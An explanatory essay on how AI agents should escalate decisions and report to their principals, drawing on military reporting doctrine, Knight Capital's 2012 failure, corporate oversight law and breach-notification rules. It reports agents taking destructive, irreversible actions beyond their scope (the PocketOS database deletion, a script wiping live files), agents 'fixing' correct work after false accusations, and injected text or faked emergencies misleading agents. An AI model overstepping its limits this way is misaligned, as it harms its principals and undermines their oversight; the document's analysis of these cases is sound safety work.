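A fixed list of actions that need approval does not rely on the agent's estimates. *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, guidance from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, lets agents read data freely, requires one reviewer for low-risk changes, and sets stricter rules for payments, deletions and messages to outsiders. Ordinary software should sort actions into these groups, because a language model that reads the same emails and web pages as the agent could be misled by the same malicious text and label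 a dangerous action as safe.

Some evidence suggests that such barriers work. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) studies agents that damage correct work when users falsely accuse them of mistakes and they try to fix it. A gate that blocked irreversible actions until the agent cited evidence or the user confirmed a second time reduced this overcorrection by about 72%. A written instruction to produce evidence first reduced it by 69%, but the gate still works when the agent ignores or misreads its instructions.

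A list of actions that need approval covers only those someone foresaw. A rule requiring approval to delete live files might not have stopped the September script, which reached them through the junctions. Automatic checks of the command itself have a similar limit. The checker in *Look Before You Leap* (Althoubi, 2026) catches 95.8% of invalid shell commands, with false alarms on 10% of valid ones, but PocketOS lost its database to a valid command.

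Lists also treat deleting an empty scratch volume the same as deleting a customer database unless someone writes in the distinction. If every deletion needs approval, the principal gets too many questions to read carefully. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) counts unnecessary check-ins on simple agentic tasks as a failing. It also says Claude should not take actions that could cause severe or irreversible harm even if someone asks it to, so approval isn't enough for some actions.

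A sensible way to combine the list and the threshold is to require approval for anything on the list, however confident the agent is. For everything else, the agent asks when its corrected confidence is below the threshold or when it can't verify a claim that the action depends on. The principal can add actions to the list or remove them based on experience, but the agent's own confidence never changes the list.

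### Holding measures

An agent that has asked a question still has to do something until the answer arrives. In *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World*, Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe (2011) describe learning this from software assistants in their own research group. Each assistant, called Friday, helped one researcher with meetings and other chores. At first, a Friday that had asked its user a question waited indefinitely while colleagues sat in the meeting room. The team then set a five-minute limit, after which Friday decided for itself. One Friday reached the limit and wrongly cancelled the group's weekly research meeting.

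Their solution was for Friday to plan its whole sequence of actions in advance. It might ask the user, wait for a set time, postpone the meeting by 15 minutes, and decide for itself only if the user still hadn't answered. Friday valued each decision by its expected quality minus the harm caused by waiting for it, and chose the sequence with the best expected result, given how likely the user was to reply at each moment. Steps that give the user more time to reply also have drawbacks. An earlier version of Friday had postponed one meeting almost 50 times, five minutes at a time, without considering the people due to attend.

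A coding or office agent has more ways to gain time. It can stage a change, preparing it in full without putting it into effect. The September agent could have built the new mirror beside the old one and then swapped their names. Renaming a folder doesn't change what its links point to, so the developer's live files would have been safe even though nobody had thought about the junctions.

Before any destructive step, the agent can also make a backup. *Parallax* (2026) requires the system to save a snapshot of whatever the action will affect. The snapshot has to be stored where the action can't reach it, unlike PocketOS's backups, and it has to work. *POLAR* (2026) describes a system that works out the steps for undoing an action and shows them to the principal before approval. Restoring one volume as a test would go further, and might have revealed the problem Railway's customer had in July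 with a volume that was still officially recoverable.

Soft deletion hides something at first and permanently removes it later. If the host doesn't offer this, the agent can detach a volume, label it and schedule its deletion for two days later. A team that needs the volume will notice that something has stopped working, which is unpleasant but much better than losing the data. The equivalent for emails and payments is delayed sending. Holding an email in the outbox for 40 minutes gives the principal in the storage example time to read a notice about it and cancel. The delay is necessary because, as *Parallax* acknowledges, a snapshot is no use once the email has been sent.

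Partial rollout limits the damage from a mistaken rule. The agent deletes a few volumes, waits long enough for someone to object, and then continues. The trial has to be large enough to reveal mistakes. If the rule is wrong about 5% of volumes, a trial of 20 has a 36% chance of containing no mistakes. With 59 volumes, that chance falls below 5%. A cap on the number of deletions also limits the damage. The old mirror held 7,332 files, and a script limited to that many deletions would have stopped after about 14 seconds. It might still have deleted some live files, but not 48,218.

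An agent can often avoid wasting time by working on something else while it waits. If it has doubts about 50 volumes, it can ask about them in one message and clear the other 2,350. That takes nearly two hours, so the answer will arrive long before the agent runs out of work. The delay then wastes almost no time, and the threshold, which idle time had lowered to 0.81, returns to at least 0.93. This works only if the answer doesn't affect the other volumes. If the doubt is about the rule for identifying unused volumes, it applies to all 2,400, and the agent should find a different job.

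If the principal doesn't reply in time, the agent can ask a second person, provided the principal has named one. AWS recommends this, along with a time limit and a safe default, which is usually to block the action. Any holding measure the agent takes while it waits still has to stay within its scope of autonomy, both in what it changes and in what it spends, and the agent should tell the principal about it in the same message as the question.

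### Does silence count as consent?

When a time limit expires without a reply, what the agent may conclude depends on whether the principal has read the notice. Suppose an agent is 90% sure that nobody needs a storage volume, and tells the principal that it will delete the volume in an hour. Suppose also that a principal who reads the notice would object within the hour to 95% of mistaken deletions and to no correct ones. If the agent knows that the principal has read the notice, silence raises its confidence to about 99.4%. If there is only a 30% chance that the principal has read it, silence raises the agent's confidence to 92.6%. If the principal is asleep for the whole hour, the agent's confidence stays at 90%.

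So silence can be strong evidence, but only to the extent that someone is likely to have seen the message. The first figure passes the strict threshold of 0.99, and the second just misses the lenient one of 0.93. Scerri and colleagues had the same difficulty with email, since an agent often can't tell whether the user has opened it. The Friday agent that cancelled the research meeting acted on silence that wasn't evidence of whether the meeting should take place.

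Being probably right is also different from having permission. If a principal has said that nobody may delete customer data without approval, that rule still applies while the principal is away. But a busy principal may much prefer objecting to one plan in forty to approving the other thirty-nine. People run offices this way, and officers send "unless otherwise directed" messages for the same reason, but the people involved have agreed to it. Without such an agreement, the agent would be making work for the principal and then treating a missed reply as approval. It could also get its way on almost anything by sending notices while the principal is asleep.

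An agent should treat silence as approval only if the principal has agreed to this in advance for that type of action. The deadline must allow for the principal's usual response time, and the action should stay reversible for at least that long afterward, in case the principal missed the notice. Zhao and colleagues set a similar condition, that the user hears of a doubt while the action can still be undone. If an action is irreversible, the agent should treat silence as a refusal.

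Doing nothing can also be irreversible, as when a security certificate expires at midnight or an insurance policy lapses because nobody paid the premium. If the agent can see the deadline coming, it should ask days earlier and get instructions for what to do if nobody replies.

### Acting first in an emergency

The law gives agents more freedom to act when danger appears without warning. Under section 665 of the German Civil Code, as translated in *Title 12. Mandate, contract for the management of the affairs of another*, an agent may depart from instructions if they can assume that the principal would approve if they knew the facts. The agent must first notify the principal and wait for a decision, unless waiting would be dangerous. The Swiss rule, article 397 in droit-bilingue.ch's *The Code of Obligations* (1911), is narrower. It allows a departure only if circumstances prevent the agent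 from getting permission and the agent can safely assume that the principal would have given it.

The costs show why an exception makes sense. Suppose an agent sees signs that a thief is using a stolen access key to copy customer records. A real theft does $200 of damage a minute, or $7,000 in the 35 minutes before the principal can answer. The agent can revoke the key at once. If the alarm is false, this costs $500, because a service stays offline for the 40 minutes the principal needs to read the message, decide and restore the service. The agent should therefore revoke the key if the chance of a real theft is above 500/7,500, or about 7%. If its only option were to wipe the server, at a cost of $50,000, the chance would have to be above about 88%. In an emergency, an agent should choose the mildest step that stops the harm, preferably one that the principal can reverse.

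An agent can test whether a situation is an emergency by asking what will get worse before the principal can reply. At PocketOS, waiting would at most have delayed a routine staging task, but the agent treated an obstacle as something it had to remove. Outsiders can also fake an emergency, for example with an email warning that the company will lose everything unless the agent acts immediately. It is safer for developers to decide beforehand which emergency steps an agent may take, such as revoking a key, pausing payments or stopping its own script, each of which halts something that a person can start again.

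Reporting at once is part of what justifies acting first. If the agent waits until the end of a two-hour run to report that it revoked the key, a false alarm keeps the service offline for 160 minutes instead of 40 and costs $2,000. Revoking the key would then be worthwhile only if the chance of a real theft were above 22%. German law has a similar requirement for people who step in without instructions. *Title 13. Agency without specific authorisation* holds someone who is warding off a danger responsible only for deliberate or grossly negligent harm, but requires them to notify the principal as soon as feasible and, if delay is no longer dangerous, to wait for a decision. By that standard, the agent may revoke the stolen key on its own, but replacing all the company's other keys can wait until the principal has read the message.

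## How do armed forces decide what a commander must be told at once?

An agent can use an escalation threshold to decide when to ask, but it still needs to know which facts its principal wants to hear at once and which can wait for the work report. Military staffs have the same problem, because a headquarters receives far more information than its commander can read. They usually solve it by having the commander approve a list of questions before the operation starts.

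### The commander's list

The US military calls the items on this list commander's critical information requirements, or CCIRs, officially defined as information the commander has identified as critical to making timely decisions. Joint Staff J7's *Commander's Critical Information Requirements (CCIRs)* (2020), an advice paper from the Joint Staff's training branch, divides them into two kinds. Priority intelligence requirements concern the enemy and the environment, such as whether enemy tanks have reached a river. Friendly force information requirements concern the commander's own troops and support, such as whether the bridging equipment has arrived.

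The intelligence staff normally proposes the questions about the enemy, planners propose those about friendly forces, and the commander approves both. Joint Staff J7 advises doing this during planning, not in the operations centre once events are under way.

Bolton and Prescott (2024), in *Commander's Critical Information Requirements*, recommend that the staff first list the decisions the commander will probably face, then work out what the commander would need to know for each. The resulting rule takes the form "if the enemy does X, and our own forces are ready to do Y, then the commander decides whether to go ahead." An agent clearing storage could use the same form: if another team's service is still reading from volumes on the deletion list, and the host can still restore the volumes already deleted, then the principal decides whether to stop the run.

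Army intelligence doctrine adds a deadline. *CCIR for Complex and Uncertain Environments* (Spinuzzi, 2007) explains that each intelligence requirement should contain one question, support a decision and give the latest time the commander could still use the answer. In the storage example, news of a wrong deletion comes too late to act on if the principal reads it more than 50 minutes afterwards, because deciding and restoring take another ten. A principal could work out such a deadline for every entry on an agent's list.

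Joint Staff J7 expects the list to change with the mission and tells headquarters to review it periodically. When a commander delegates a decision, the related question should move to the subordinate too. Otherwise subordinates must keep reporting upwards on decisions that are now theirs, which slows them down. Likewise, if a company lets one employee approve storage deletions, the agent should send its deletion notices to that employee.

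### Events that only require notification

Commanders also want to hear about events that call for no decision. If a soldier dies in an accident, the commander may have nothing to decide but still has to inform higher headquarters and perhaps the press. Joint Staff J7 keeps such events separate from commander's critical information requirements (CCIRs), in serious incident reports and "wake-up criteria", the criteria for waking the commander. Bolton and Prescott call them commander's notification requirements.

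The separation matters because a headquarters uses its CCIRs to decide where to send reconnaissance and what its analysts work on. A list full of accidents and minor clashes wastes that effort and, according to Joint Staff J7, draws senior commanders into details their subordinates should handle.

Many headquarters put their notification criteria in a table, with types of event down the side and officers along the top. In Joint Staff J7's example, a minor exchange of fire is reported to one of five senior officers, a major one to four, and a death to all five. A headquarters also has to decide what counts as notifying someone, since an email or a word to the commander's aide may not be enough.

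An AI agent's principal needs both kinds of message. If the agent deletes something and the host can still reverse the deletion, the principal can use the news to decide whether to ask for that. There may be nothing to decide about an email that has already gone to the wrong customer, but the principal would want to hear about it before the customer calls.

### A fast report, then a full one

Military messages carry a precedence level that shows how urgent they are. The US levels, from most to least urgent, are FLASH, IMMEDIATE, PRIORITY and ROUTINE. In an example from Joint Staff J7, one headquarters sends answers to the commander's critical information requirements (CCIRs) and reports of the most serious incidents as FLASH, and reports of other serious incidents as IMMEDIATE. It uses FLASH when enemy fire brings down an aircraft, and IMMEDIATE when a command post loses communications for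 more than two hours.

For serious incidents, US forces use a system called OPREP-3, short for operational report. A unit sends a quick, incomplete report by voice or chat, so that someone can confirm receipt immediately, and follows it with a fuller written one. The current deadlines for the Air Force and Space Force come from the Department of the Air Force's *Operational Reporting* (2026), issued on 1 July:

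| Report | Used for | Quick report | Written report |
|---|---|---|---|
| PINNACLE NUCFLASH | Events that could create a risk of nuclear war | 5 minutes after the incident | 1 hour after the incident |
| PINNACLE | Other events of national interest | 15 minutes after the incident | 1 hour after the incident |
| BEELINE | Events the service's leaders must hear of immediately | 30 minutes after the incident | 1 hour after someone acknowledges the quick report |
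| DAF CCIR | Less urgent events for the same leaders | 30 minutes after the incident | 4 hours after someone acknowledges the quick report |

The U.S. Marine Corps' *Operations Event/Incident Report (OPREP-3) Reporting* (2013), an order that Semper Admin still lists as active, requires a voice report within 30 minutes of a serious incident below the level of national interest, and a written report within six hours. The order also lists the other services' deadlines at the time. The Navy required a written report within an hour and the Army within 12 or 24 hours, but every service required an initial report within 30 minutes.

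The voice report needs only the date, time, place, people or unit involved, and a general description. The Marine Corps reasons that it is more important to report that something has happened than to report everything at once. The Air Force forbids units to delay a report while they gather more facts or check whether another unit is already sending it, and its watch staff may not delay a report over grammar.

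Such haste produces mistakes, so the Air Force has standard ways to correct them. A follow-up report contains only new information, and a corrected report states what has changed. If the event turns out not to have been reportable, the sender tells everyone who received the first report that it wasn't. Because mistakes in the first report are easy to correct, the risk of making one is not a good reason to delay it.

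Units also have instructions for borderline cases. The Marines must report an incident if property damage reaches or might reach $200,000, without waiting for an official estimate. Their general rule is to report when in doubt. NETC, the US Navy's training command, tells anyone unsure of an incident's category to choose the higher one. These rules make it less likely that an incident goes unreported, but they also produce more messages, and too many messages cause alert fatigue.

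The Marine Corps lets units count the reporting deadline from when they learn of an incident, while the Air Force counts it from the incident itself. The Air Force's method suits AI agents better because the recovery window also starts with the action. Suppose the storage agent notices a wrong deletion after 25 minutes and reports it within a second. It would meet any deadline counted from awareness, but the principal would still finish restoring the volume five minutes too late.

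### "Unless otherwise directed"

A naval officer can also report before acting. The officer tells a superior what they intend to do, adds "UNODIR" ("unless otherwise directed"), and goes ahead if the superior doesn't object. The US Navy calls this command by negation. The superior can stop the plan at any time, and the subordinate keeps the superior informed throughout.

Armed forces delegated in this way long before the acronym existed. Before radio, a captain out of sight of the flagship could not ask for orders. The Department of the Navy's *Naval Command and Control* (1995) describes how Admiral Nelson explained his intentions to his captains at length before a battle, then left them almost complete freedom. At Trafalgar in 1805, he manoeuvred the British fleet with three general tactical signals.

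The modern practice of letting captains act on their own initiative developed in the 1980s, when satellites, airborne radar and underwater sensors gave a fleet commander more information than one person could use while also directing every ship. The practice freed the commander to think about the whole battle. It also lets ships keep fighting when an enemy jams their communications.

Unlike a notice sent afterwards, such a message lets an AI agent's principal object before the agent acts. The storage agent would have to announce a deletion at least 35 minutes ahead, but if the principal objected in time, there would be nothing to restore.

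But a superior's silence means more in a navy than a principal's usually does to an agent, because the superior has accepted the arrangement beforehand and has staff on watch to read incoming messages.

Command by negation has drawbacks even in the Navy. Superiors who receive a steady flow of reports are tempted to interfere, which defeats the purpose. A captain's action may also make sense locally but escalate a wider crisis. Similarly, an agent that clears one team's storage can do exactly what that team wants but break something another team relies on.

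### How the lists fail in practice

Officers have complained about commander's critical information requirements (CCIRs) for as long as the doctrine has existed. Spinuzzi counted more than 15 purposes for them in a single Army manual and reduced them to four: supporting decisions, keeping the commander's understanding of the situation current, assessing whether the operation is working, and managing the flow of information. One list can hardly serve all four purposes well, because a question whose answer triggers a decision has to be narrow and soon expires, while a question about whether a campaign is succeeding may stay open for months.

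Colonel Gregory Fontenot, who commanded a brigade in Bosnia from December 1995, began with questions tied to decisions he expected to make. They soon became irrelevant, and he replaced them with broader ones about the population, the economy and his own troops' effectiveness. Units in Iraq later kept separate standing and temporary lists, many of them longer than the ten-item maximum that doctrine recommended.

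Spinuzzi wanted the Army to stop using CCIRs to manage information. He argued that experienced commanders recognise patterns by looking through material themselves, and that a short list that filters what reaches them could hide those patterns. This is a good objection to any filter that removes information. It is weaker for AI agents if the list only determines which events interrupt the principal, and the principal can still open the execution record at any time.

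Seventeen years later, Bolton and Prescott had nearly the opposite worry. They concluded from exercises and official collections of lessons learned that staffs were writing requirements that weren't tied to any decision and confusing CCIRs with notification requirements. The confusion persists in official practice. NETC uses "CCIR" for a list of reportable incidents, and in 2026 the Air Force named an incident report the "DAF CCIR".

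Joint Staff J7 agrees about the confusion but thinks that tying every requirement to a predictable decision is too narrow for senior headquarters, where commanders also need to know whether the campaign is achieving its aims. An older Army manual that Spinuzzi cites answered a similar objection. Critics had said that a commander needs to know about enemy use of chemical weapons even if no decision depends on it. The manual replied that the staff should plan the response in advance, such as moving supply routes or sending decontamination units, which would give the commander a decision to make.

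That reply works when planners can foresee the response. Spinuzzi based the priority on the type of operation, putting decisions first in conventional battles and assessment first in long campaigns against insurgents. The same division makes sense for AI agents. A two-hour deletion run mostly needs questions tied to decisions, but an agent that buys supplies all year should also regularly tell its principal whether prices and deliveries are still acceptable.

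Lists also go out of date. Salerno (2025), in *Critical Information for Informed Decision Making*, describes an exercise in which the US 1st Armored Division planned to win by moving fast. A difficult river crossing gave the enemy time to set up strong air defences, so the division changed to a slower attack led by artillery and helicopters. Its staff kept reviewing the questions about the enemy but did not review those about its own forces until halfway through the exercise. Salerno, one of the division's planners, writes that this created a blind spot, and he believes regular revision would have shown how much the new plan depended on forward refuelling points for the helicopters.

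Other officers report similar problems. The U.S. Army's *Staff Facilitation of Commander Decision-Making in LSCO* (2023), based on several large exercises, finds that staff processes often fail to supply what commanders need for their decisions. Captain Bill Shafley of the US Navy says that jargon, including CCIRs, makes commanders' statements of intent hard to act on. These are professional judgements, mostly from exercises, and none of these writers measures how often a poor list of CCIRs led to a bad decision.

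### What carries over to AI agents

The list itself carries over well to AI agents. A principal can write down what they want to hear about immediately, what can wait for the work report, and who should get the message if they are away. The agent can then check every command it runs against the list without getting tired. The principal must still revise the list whenever the job changes, which Salerno's division failed to do.

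The two-stage report suits agents even better than it suits people. At PocketOS, the agent's first message would have been useful if it had reported deleting a volume, which one and when, and that it hadn't checked whether the volume held live data. An agent has all of that information as soon as the command finishes, so it can send the message in seconds. It can report later whether a backup exists.

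Military deadlines depend on someone being available to receive the report. The Air Force expects its command centres to acknowledge most OPREP-3 reports within five minutes, and a unit that hears nothing must contact a command centre for help. If the storage agent's principal had a colleague on watch who read messages that quickly and could order a restoration, the whole response would take 15 minutes instead of 40. The agent could then report 45 minutes of deletions in one message and still leave enough time to restore them all. Few principals can pay for such a watch, but an agent can at least try another channel when nobody acknowledges an urgent message.

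Principals could also borrow the military's drills. In a WHITE PINNACLE exercise, a unit sends a simulated urgent report, which has to arrive within 20 minutes. An agent could occasionally send its principal a message clearly marked as a test and time the reply, so that it wouldn't have to guess how long the principal takes to answer.

Shared training is much harder to replace. Nelson could leave his captains alone because they knew how he thought. Within 60 days of a commander's assignment, the Air Force trains them in reporting, and it repeats the training every year. A principal may have used an agent for only a week, and an update can replace the model with one that escalates far more or far less often. Developers can test a model on more cases than any captain will ever meet, but that doesn't teach it what a particular principal cares about.

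AI agents also have no good equivalent of rank. Anyone who knows an officer's rank and post knows roughly what that officer may decide. An agent's access token shows only what the software will let it do, and PocketOS's token allowed far more than Crane intended.

The U.S. Navy relies on its commanding officers to communicate openly and honestly, especially in a crisis, and an officer who conceals a serious incident can lose their command. The Department of the Navy holds that a commander can delegate authority but not responsibility or accountability. When an admiral delegates authority to a captain, both answer for the ship. An AI agent has no career to lose and can't share responsibility in this way, which is a good reason to give it less freedom than a captain.

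These differences matter most when something happens that isn't on the list. Army doctrine calls this exceptional information, meaning facts that would have answered a CCIR if anyone had thought to ask, and expects staffs to treat it as urgently as the listed items. Officers recognise it through training and experience they share with their commander. An agent may not recognise it, so its list should include some entries that describe a boundary instead of a particular event. "Tell me before you change anything outside this folder" would have covered the September deletions, if the agent had checked which folders its script would affect.

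## How do companies make sure that bad news reaches the top?

On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares, lost more than $460 million through 45 minutes of faulty automated trading. Its computers had started emailing staff about the underlying fault 89 minutes before the market opened.

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market, investigated the case. Its order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), gives the fullest account of that morning. Knight accepted the order without admitting or denying most of its findings.

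### Ninety-seven emails

Knight had been preparing for a New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors' orders, which started that day. From 27 July it installed new code on its order router, the software that splits customers' orders into smaller ones and sends them to exchanges. The code was installed on a few servers at a time. A technician missed one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work.

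The eighth server still held Power Peg, a function Knight had stopped using in 2003. It had originally counted the shares traded so that it would stop once a customer's order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the code without testing the effect on Power Peg. The new code later reused Power Peg's old on-switch. When the market opened, orders meant for the new code started Power Peg on the eighth server, with nothing to stop it. From 212 customer orders, the router produced 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Another part of Knight's system had registered that the orders were complete, but that information never reached the router.

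The warning emails came from a different batch of orders, which customers had marked for trading before the market opened. These orders reached the router early and caused an error, which an internal system emailed to a group of staff. By 9:30 it had sent 97 messages, each naming the router and describing the error as "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed such messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't review them when they arrived. Nobody used them to diagnose the problem after the market opened, either.

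Staff had almost an hour and a half to act on the emails, and copying the missing code onto one server would presumably have taken a few minutes. But the emails went to a group, where each person could assume that a colleague was reading them, and nothing in them indicated what would happen at 9:30. To understand the danger, a reader had to remember a function that Knight had retired nine years before and work out why its name had come up again.

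Senior staff did notice trouble once trading began. Their monitoring screen showed large positions building up in an account Knight used for trades its systems couldn't match to an order. The account had a $2 million limit, but the screen didn't show it, and nothing stopped the router when the account exceeded it. The screen also sent no automatic alerts and lagged when trading was heavy. Knight ended up with unwanted positions of about $6.65 billion. At the average rate those positions grew, the account would have passed its limit in about a second.

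At that speed, telling a person helped only if that person could disconnect the router immediately. Knight had no procedure for deciding when to do that. Its engineers tried to repair the system while it was still trading, and removed the new code from the seven servers that had been working correctly. Those servers then began to run Power Peg too.

Knight paid $12 million to settle the case, which the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under a rule requiring brokers to control the risks of their access to the market. Most of the violations concerned missing limits and checks, and an automatic cut-off would have protected Knight even if nobody had read the emails. But the SEC also found that Knight could have prevented the event by including the emails in its system monitoring.

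Knight had missed an earlier warning as well. In October 2011 one of its trading desks accidentally used test data in the live market and lost nearly $7.5 million. The company fixed that desk's system and did not ask whether its other systems could send mistaken orders.

### Who has to pass bad news upwards

In 1963, the Supreme Court of Delaware, where many large US companies are incorporated, held that directors need not run a "corporate system of espionage" to find wrongdoing they had no reason to suspect. Another Delaware court interpreted that ruling narrowly in *Caremark* in 1996. Since then, directors have had to make a good-faith effort to set up a reporting system that brings them timely and accurate information.

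In January 2023 the Delaware Court of Chancery confirmed that officers, the executives who run a company from day to day, have the same duty within their own areas. The court relied partly on the duty to inform that officers owe as the company's agents. An officer can breach the oversight duty by making no real effort to set up a reporting system, or by ignoring signs of wrongdoing that have reached them ("red flags").

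The case concerned David Fairhurst, who ran human resources at McDonald's. Shareholders alleged that his department ignored complaints of sexual harassment, that employees feared retaliation for complaining, and that he told the board nothing. Workers had twice filed coordinated complaints with a federal agency and then gone on strike, the first time in 30 cities. The court described a survey of female workers in which more than 71% said they had suffered negative consequences for reporting harassment. Shareholders also accused Fairhurst of harassing employees himself. If the shareholders were right, the person in charge of McDonald's official channel for complaints had a strong personal reason not to pass them on.

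An officer is normally responsible only for red flags in their own area. But Latham & Watkins' *Delaware Chancery Court Extends Oversight Duties to Non-Director Corporate Officers* explains that officers must also report credible information that the company may be breaking the law, even if it concerns another area. Shareholders have to prove bad faith, so an officer who is merely careless, or who passes on the news a month late, will usually avoid liability.

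On 1 March 2023 the court dismissed the entire lawsuit, including the claims against Fairhurst, according to Simpson Thacher's *Delaware Chancery Court Dismisses McDonald's Derivative Lawsuit On Demand Futility Grounds* (2023). It found that the shareholders had no valid claim against the directors and had not shown that asking the board to sue the officers would have been futile. The January ruling on officers' duties still stands. In *Segway v. Cai*, decided that December, the same court applied the duty to a company's former president but dismissed the claim because the duty doesn't cover everyday business problems.

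### When the first person does nothing

Lawyers who represent listed companies before the SEC have more exact instructions. Since 2003, Part 205 of the SEC's rules (SEC, 2012) has required a lawyer who finds credible evidence of a serious legal violation to report it "forthwith" to the company's chief legal officer, or to both that officer and the chief executive. The evidence is sufficient if a competent lawyer could not reasonably avoid concluding from it that a violation was likely, so the lawyer doesn't have to be certain.

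The chief legal officer must then look into the matter. If the officer finds no violation, they must tell the lawyer why. Otherwise the officer must take all reasonable steps to get the company to respond properly, and tell the lawyer what those steps were. A lawyer who doesn't get an appropriate response within a reasonable time must take the evidence to the board's audit committee, or to other independent directors or the full board if there is no such committee. If reporting to the chief legal officer and chief executive would be futile, the lawyer may go straight to the directors. A lawyer who believes the company dismissed them for reporting may also tell the board.

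A lawyer who goes over an executive's head in this way is still loyal to the client, which is the company and not the executives who give the lawyer instructions. Part 205 states that telling the company's own officers or directors reveals no client secrets. The same reasoning applies to an AI agent that an employee uses at work. If the agent takes an unanswered notice to a second person whom the employer has named, it is still reporting to its principal, the employer.

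Part 205's reliance on the lawyer's judgment is a bigger weakness when applied to fast systems. The lawyer decides what counts as a reasonable time and an appropriate response, and a lawyer who depends on the executive for future work has a reason to give the executive more time.

### When the clock starts

Other rules set deadlines in hours or days. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) distinguishes a controller, which decides why and how to use personal data, from a processor, which handles the data on the controller's behalf. Accidental loss of personal data counts as a breach, so the law can apply when an agent deletes such data. If the GDPR had applied to the PocketOS bookings, the car-rental firms would probably have been controllers and PocketOS their processor.

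Article 33 of the GDPR requires a processor to tell the controller of a breach without undue delay after becoming aware of it. The controller then has 72 hours to notify the data protection authority, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone's rights at risk. A controller that takes longer must explain why, and one that doesn't yet have all the facts may send them in stages. The EU's data protection authorities say in their guidance that a processor need not assess the risk before telling the controller, because the controller is responsible for that assessment.

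NIS2, the EU's 2022 directive on cybersecurity, covers organisations such as power companies, hospitals and cloud providers. After a significant incident, they send an early warning, a fuller notification and a final report, much as military units follow a quick report with a longer one. The recipient should reply to the early warning within 24 hours where possible. Under NIS2, notifying does not in itself increase an organisation's liability, a protection the workers at McDonald's seem to have lacked in practice.

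US-listed companies have to tell investors about serious cybersecurity incidents under Item 1.05 of the SEC's Form 8-K. They have four business days from the day they determine that an incident is material, which may be long after they discover it. The draft rule set this starting point, according to the law firm Taft's summary, *SEC Proposes New Current and Periodic Cybersecurity Disclosure Rules*, and the final rule, adopted in 2023, kept it.

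| Rule | Who reports to whom | Clock starts when the reporter | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, processor | Processor to controller | becomes aware of the breach | Without undue delay |
| GDPR, controller | Controller to data protection authority | becomes aware of the breach | 72 hours, where feasible |
| NIS2 | Organisation to national authority or response team | becomes aware of a significant incident | Early warning in 24 hours, notification in 72 hours, final report a month after the notification |
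| SEC, Item 1.05 | Listed company to investors | decides that the incident is material | Four business days |

Suppose a company discovers an intruder in its systems at nine on a Monday morning. If it is a controller under the GDPR and learns at the same moment that the intruder copied personal data, it has until nine on Thursday to report the breach. The SEC's four-day deadline runs from when the company finds the incident material. If it does so that same Monday, it has until Friday to report. If it takes two weeks to decide, it can report as late as the Friday of the third week, 18 days after the discovery, and still meet the deadline. Each day spent deciding postpones the deadline by about a day, so a company that would prefer to stay quiet can gain time by ordering another assessment.

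The SEC anticipated this and requires companies to decide whether an incident is material "without unreasonable delay" after discovering it. But outsiders rarely know when a company had enough evidence to decide, so a breach is hard to prove.

A clock that starts with awareness has a milder form of the same problem. A controller that doesn't monitor its systems learns of breaches late and starts its 72 hours late. The EU authorities' guidance also treats a controller as aware only once it is reasonably certain of a breach, and normally only once its processor has told it, so the processor's delay doesn't count toward the 72 hours. Only a clock that starts with the event itself avoids this problem, but it would be unfair to a company that could not have known about an intruder.

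The SEC's choice is defensible because investors can't repair the breach, and a notice is of little use to them until someone has estimated the damage. Trade associations argue that even the present rule makes companies disclose incidents too soon. According to LexBlog, they say Item 1.05 gives investors less useful information and exposes companies to lawsuits over incomplete early disclosures. They want the SEC to rescind it or, failing that, to define a cybersecurity incident more narrowly. The requirement was still in force in April 2026, when SIFMA's *Joint Trades Letter on Reforming Regulation S-K* (2026) described the disclosure as mandatory.

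The European deadlines for reporting data breaches may change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed giving controllers 96 hours to notify authorities, and requiring notification only for breaches likely to cause a high risk. The member states agreed their own position on 21 October 2026, which the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) presents as a simplification. Their position would also lengthen deadlines and revise which breaches companies have to report, according to Diario Sabemos' *Bruselas quiere simplificar el RGPD* (2026). That article stressed on 3 November that no obligation had changed yet. The Council still has to negotiate the final text with the European Parliament and the Commission in talks known as trilogues (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*).

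A report that arrives after 72 hours is still useful to an authority because its main jobs are to supervise the response and protect the people affected. Someone trying to recover data usually can't wait that long. A customer who first heard of a deletion after 72 hours would have missed Railway's 48-hour recovery window by a day.

### Who gets the call at night

Companies that run online services can't wait days either, because their customers notice an outage within minutes. Most give each incident a severity level. The names and definitions vary, but a typical scale runs from SEV1, for an outage or data loss that affects many customers, down to SEV4 or SEV5, for a fault that can wait until working hours. The level determines whom to wake, how quickly they must respond and whether to tell the executives. Like the US Navy's training command, teams often tell people who are unsure to choose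 the more serious level and lower it later.

An error's severity rating has to reflect its effect on the business, which may not be clear from the wording of the message. "Power Peg disabled," for example, sounds harmless. It would have been safer for Knight to rate any error from its order router as high severity until an engineer had explained it.

For the urgent levels, a rota names one on-call engineer. Paging software rings that engineer's phone, and they press a button to acknowledge the alert. If nobody acknowledges it within a set time, the software calls a backup, then, after another wait, a manager. Google's handbook *Site Reliability Engineering* (2016) gives typical response times of five minutes for services where users notice a fault at once and 30 minutes for less urgent systems.

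If unanswered alerts had escalated every five minutes, Knight's first error at 8:01 would have reached a backup at 8:06 and a manager at 8:11, 79 minutes before the market opened. An email to a group doesn't escalate if nobody reads it, and the sender can't tell whether it was ignored or a colleague is already dealing with it.

A tired engineer can acknowledge an alert and fall asleep again without fixing anything, so some teams set a second timer that restarts the alert if the incident is still open after a certain time. In a serious incident, many teams also appoint an incident commander, who coordinates the work and can order a shutdown, and a separate person to update executives and customers at fixed intervals. The engineers can then concentrate on the repair.

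### Building the same chain for an agent

An AI agent's notices need to go to a named person who can act on them. The employee who started the job is the obvious choice, but may not have permission to restore a volume or stop the agent. The first minutes after a notice are then spent finding someone who does. It is better to choose the recipient and test their access before the job starts.

The agent's time limit for reporting should start when it acts, as in the Air Force's rules. Companies can reasonably start theirs when they discover a breach, because an intruder can hide for months, but that reason doesn't apply to an agent's own commands.

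In the storage example, suppose the agent has five minutes to report a wrong deletion. It deletes the volume at minute 0. At minute 10 it sees an error from a service that used the volume, and at minute 30 it concludes that the deletion was a mistake. The principal still needs 40 minutes to respond, and the host can restore the volume until minute 60.

| Clock starts with | Latest report | Volume restored | Result |
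|---|---|---|---|
| The deletion | Minute 5 | Minute 45 | 15 minutes to spare |
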